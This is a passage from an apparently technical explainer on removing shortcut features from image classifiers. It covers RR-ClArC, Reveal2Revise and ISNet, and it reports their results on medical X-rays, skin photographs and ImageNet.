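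Separating the foreground from the background does not help if the shortcut is in the foreground, as when the heart and lung tissue in an X-ray contains traces of the image's source.

### Penalising a direction in a hidden layer

A shortcut with no specific location may still have a recognisable effect on a network's hidden layers. In *From Hope to Safety* (2024), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues proposed RR-ClArC, which applies the idea of RRR to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each image in a sample contains the shortcut, not a mask.

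Let a(x) be the list of activations that image x produces in a late layer, and let t be 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 if not. The method estimates the shortcut's direction as

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where ā and t̄ are averages over the sample. Because t takes only two values, h points from the average activations of images without the shortcut to the average of those with it.

Earlier methods usually trained a linear classifier to separate images with the shortcut from images without it, then used the classifier's weights as the shortcut's direction in activation space. These weights can point in the wrong direction when units share noise. Suppose one unit's activation is the shortcut signal plus noise, and another's is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), but adding the shortcut to an image changes the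 activations by (1, 0). When Dreyer and colleagues added known shortcuts to images, their estimate of the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change in VGG-16's activations, compared with below 0.6 for the classifier-based directions.

The guidance loss is the squared sensitivity of the output f to a small step in that direction:

L = (∇ₐf · h)²

If f = 2a₁ + a₂ in the two-unit case, the gradient is (2, 1) and the loss along (1, 0) is 4. The loss reaches zero only when the network stops using the first unit. If the loss used the wrong direction, (1, −1), it would also be zero when both units had equal weights, even though the shortcut would still affect the output. Training must leave the layers up to the chosen one unchanged, or h would no longer describe the shortcut.

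Dreyer and colleagues tested four shortcuts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the lowest bits of pixel values in skin photographs, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and shirt collars, which rarely appear with blonde hair in a set of celebrity portraits. The table gives VGG-16's percentage accuracy first on images without the shortcut, then on images that all contain it, regardless of class.

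| Shortcut | No correction | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

RRR could do little about the brightness and hidden-message shortcuts, because its mask had to cover the entire image. The timestamp is a fairer comparison because RRR had exact masks for it, but it still scored 13 points lower than RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC also had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on images with the shortcut in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. It added about 20 per cent to VGG-16's training time, compared with 73 per cent for RRR. RR-ClArC sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy by more than this table shows. On hair colour, EfficientNet fell from 96.6 to 92.0 per cent.

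### Finding the shortcut before correcting it

RR-ClArC requires someone to know what the shortcut is. Reveal2Revise, a procedure that joins detection to correction, is meant for cases where nobody does. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended it and applied it to skin photographs, images from inside the gut and chest X-rays, as well as heart recordings. It works as follows:

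1. For all images of one class, use LRP to compute how much each unit in a hidden layer contributed to the prediction, and group images with similar patterns.
2. Have an expert inspect the unusual groups and decide whether each reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.
3. Estimate a direction from the images with the shortcut, and rank the rest of the dataset by how strongly their activations point that way.
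4. Check the top-ranked images by hand, correct their labels and estimate the direction again.
5. Fine-tune the network with a penalty, then test it with and without the shortcut.

In a melanoma classifier, the groups revealed rulers, a bluish tint and the black circle that some microscopes leave around the picture. The ranking also found images with rulers that earlier annotators had missed. Its quality varied by layer, with an AUC for pacemakers in X-rays of 0.70 in an early layer of VGG16 and 0.98 in a later one. The search may miss a shortcut that is so common in a class that it no longer looks unusual.

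LRP can also trace the direction back to the pixels and produce masks for RRR. These automatic masks worked about as well as exact ones with VGG16, but less well with ResNet50.

For the correction step, Pahde and colleagues added a black circle to melanoma photographs, a timestamp to pictures of diseased guts, and extra brightness to X-rays of enlarged hearts. The results below follow that order and give accuracy in per cent when every test image contains the shortcut. RRR has no result for brightness because Pahde and colleagues considered brightness impossible to mask.

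| Network | No correction | RRR, exact masks | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25 / 67 / 53 | 73 / 96 / – | 64 / 95 / 82 |
| ResNet50 | 28 / 62 / 44 | 51 / 82 / – | 76 / 96 / 79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27 / 42 / 25 | 59 / 54 / – | 31 / 42 / 31 |

Neither penalty is better in general. For shortcuts with a clear location, RRR did better on VGG16 and the transformer, while RR-ClArC did better on ResNet50. RR-ClArC handled the brightness shortcut well in both convolutional networks but barely helped in the transformer.

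The transformer result shows that a network can satisfy a hidden-layer penalty and still use the shortcut, much as other networks do with penalties on explanation maps. The transformer's measured sensitivity to the circle's direction fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy rose by only four points. The direction was good at identifying images with the circle (AUC 0.97), so the circle probably also affected the score through other directions.

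A shortcut's direction can also overlap with useful evidence. In skin photographs, colours that indicate a lesion may share a direction with ordinary variation in skin tone. When Pahde and colleagues deleted the circle's direction from VGG16's activations without retraining, accuracy on photographs without the circle fell from 85 to 42 per cent. Deleting it only when the circle seemed present kept accuracy at 84 per cent.

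### When the background is useful or harmless

The same feature can be a shortcut for one class and proper evidence for another. A timestamp is irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a tench (a fish), but the features that detect timestamps also help a model recognise digital clocks and scoreboards. Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the tench score's sensitivity to the timestamp direction, which preserved accuracy on the classes that need those features. Applying the penalty to every class reduced accuracy on those classes.

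Choosing a mask also means choosing which cues to exclude. Bassi and colleagues deliberately picked face attributes that are visible only in the face. They note that for an attribute such as gender, an ISNet would learn to ignore cues outside the face, and that whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. A tight lung mask can also exclude signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart.

If the background is harmless, guidance has nothing to correct and may still make the model worse. Bassi and colleagues measured this on the face photographs without planted shapes and on 112,179 Stanford chest X-rays from CheXpert. The X-ray networks had to recognise five lung conditions and the absence of any finding. Their out-of-distribution test used 2,265 X-rays from a hospital in Massachusetts.

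| Network | Faces, macro F1 | Stanford, AUC | Massachusetts, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| ISNet | 0.795 | 0.735 | 0.687 |
| RRR | 0.776 | 0.759 | 0.691 |
| Pipeline | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.721 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.743 |

On faces, the differences are within the margins of error of about 0.03. On X-rays, the ISNet scored 0.067 lower at Stanford, far more than the margin of about 0.01, and 0.033 lower in Massachusetts, where the margins are wider and overlap. The multi-task U-Net, which had relied heavily on planted shapes, had the highest score at both hospitals.

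Missing context probably doesn't explain most of the ISNet's drop in performance, because the pipeline's classifier also received only the lungs and still matched the unguided network in Massachusetts. The guidance loss may have made the task harder to learn. Bassi and colleagues chose its weight using images with planted shapes, so the weight may have been higher than these X-rays needed, although they doubt that lowering it would have helped much.

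When the X-ray experiment was repeated with shapes added to the training images, the unguided network's AUC on Massachusetts X-rays without shapes was 0.622 and the ISNet's was 0.700. In this task, guidance raised AUC by 0.078 when there was a strong background shortcut and lowered it by about 0.033 when there was none.

Bassi and colleagues conclude that strong background shortcuts in X-ray datasets come mainly from mixing images from different hospitals. The CheXpert dataset comes from a single hospital, but it has a different kind of shortcut, because pacemakers are more common in its patients with enlarged hearts. A pacemaker can overlap the lungs in an X-ray, and a lung mask would then leave it in the image.
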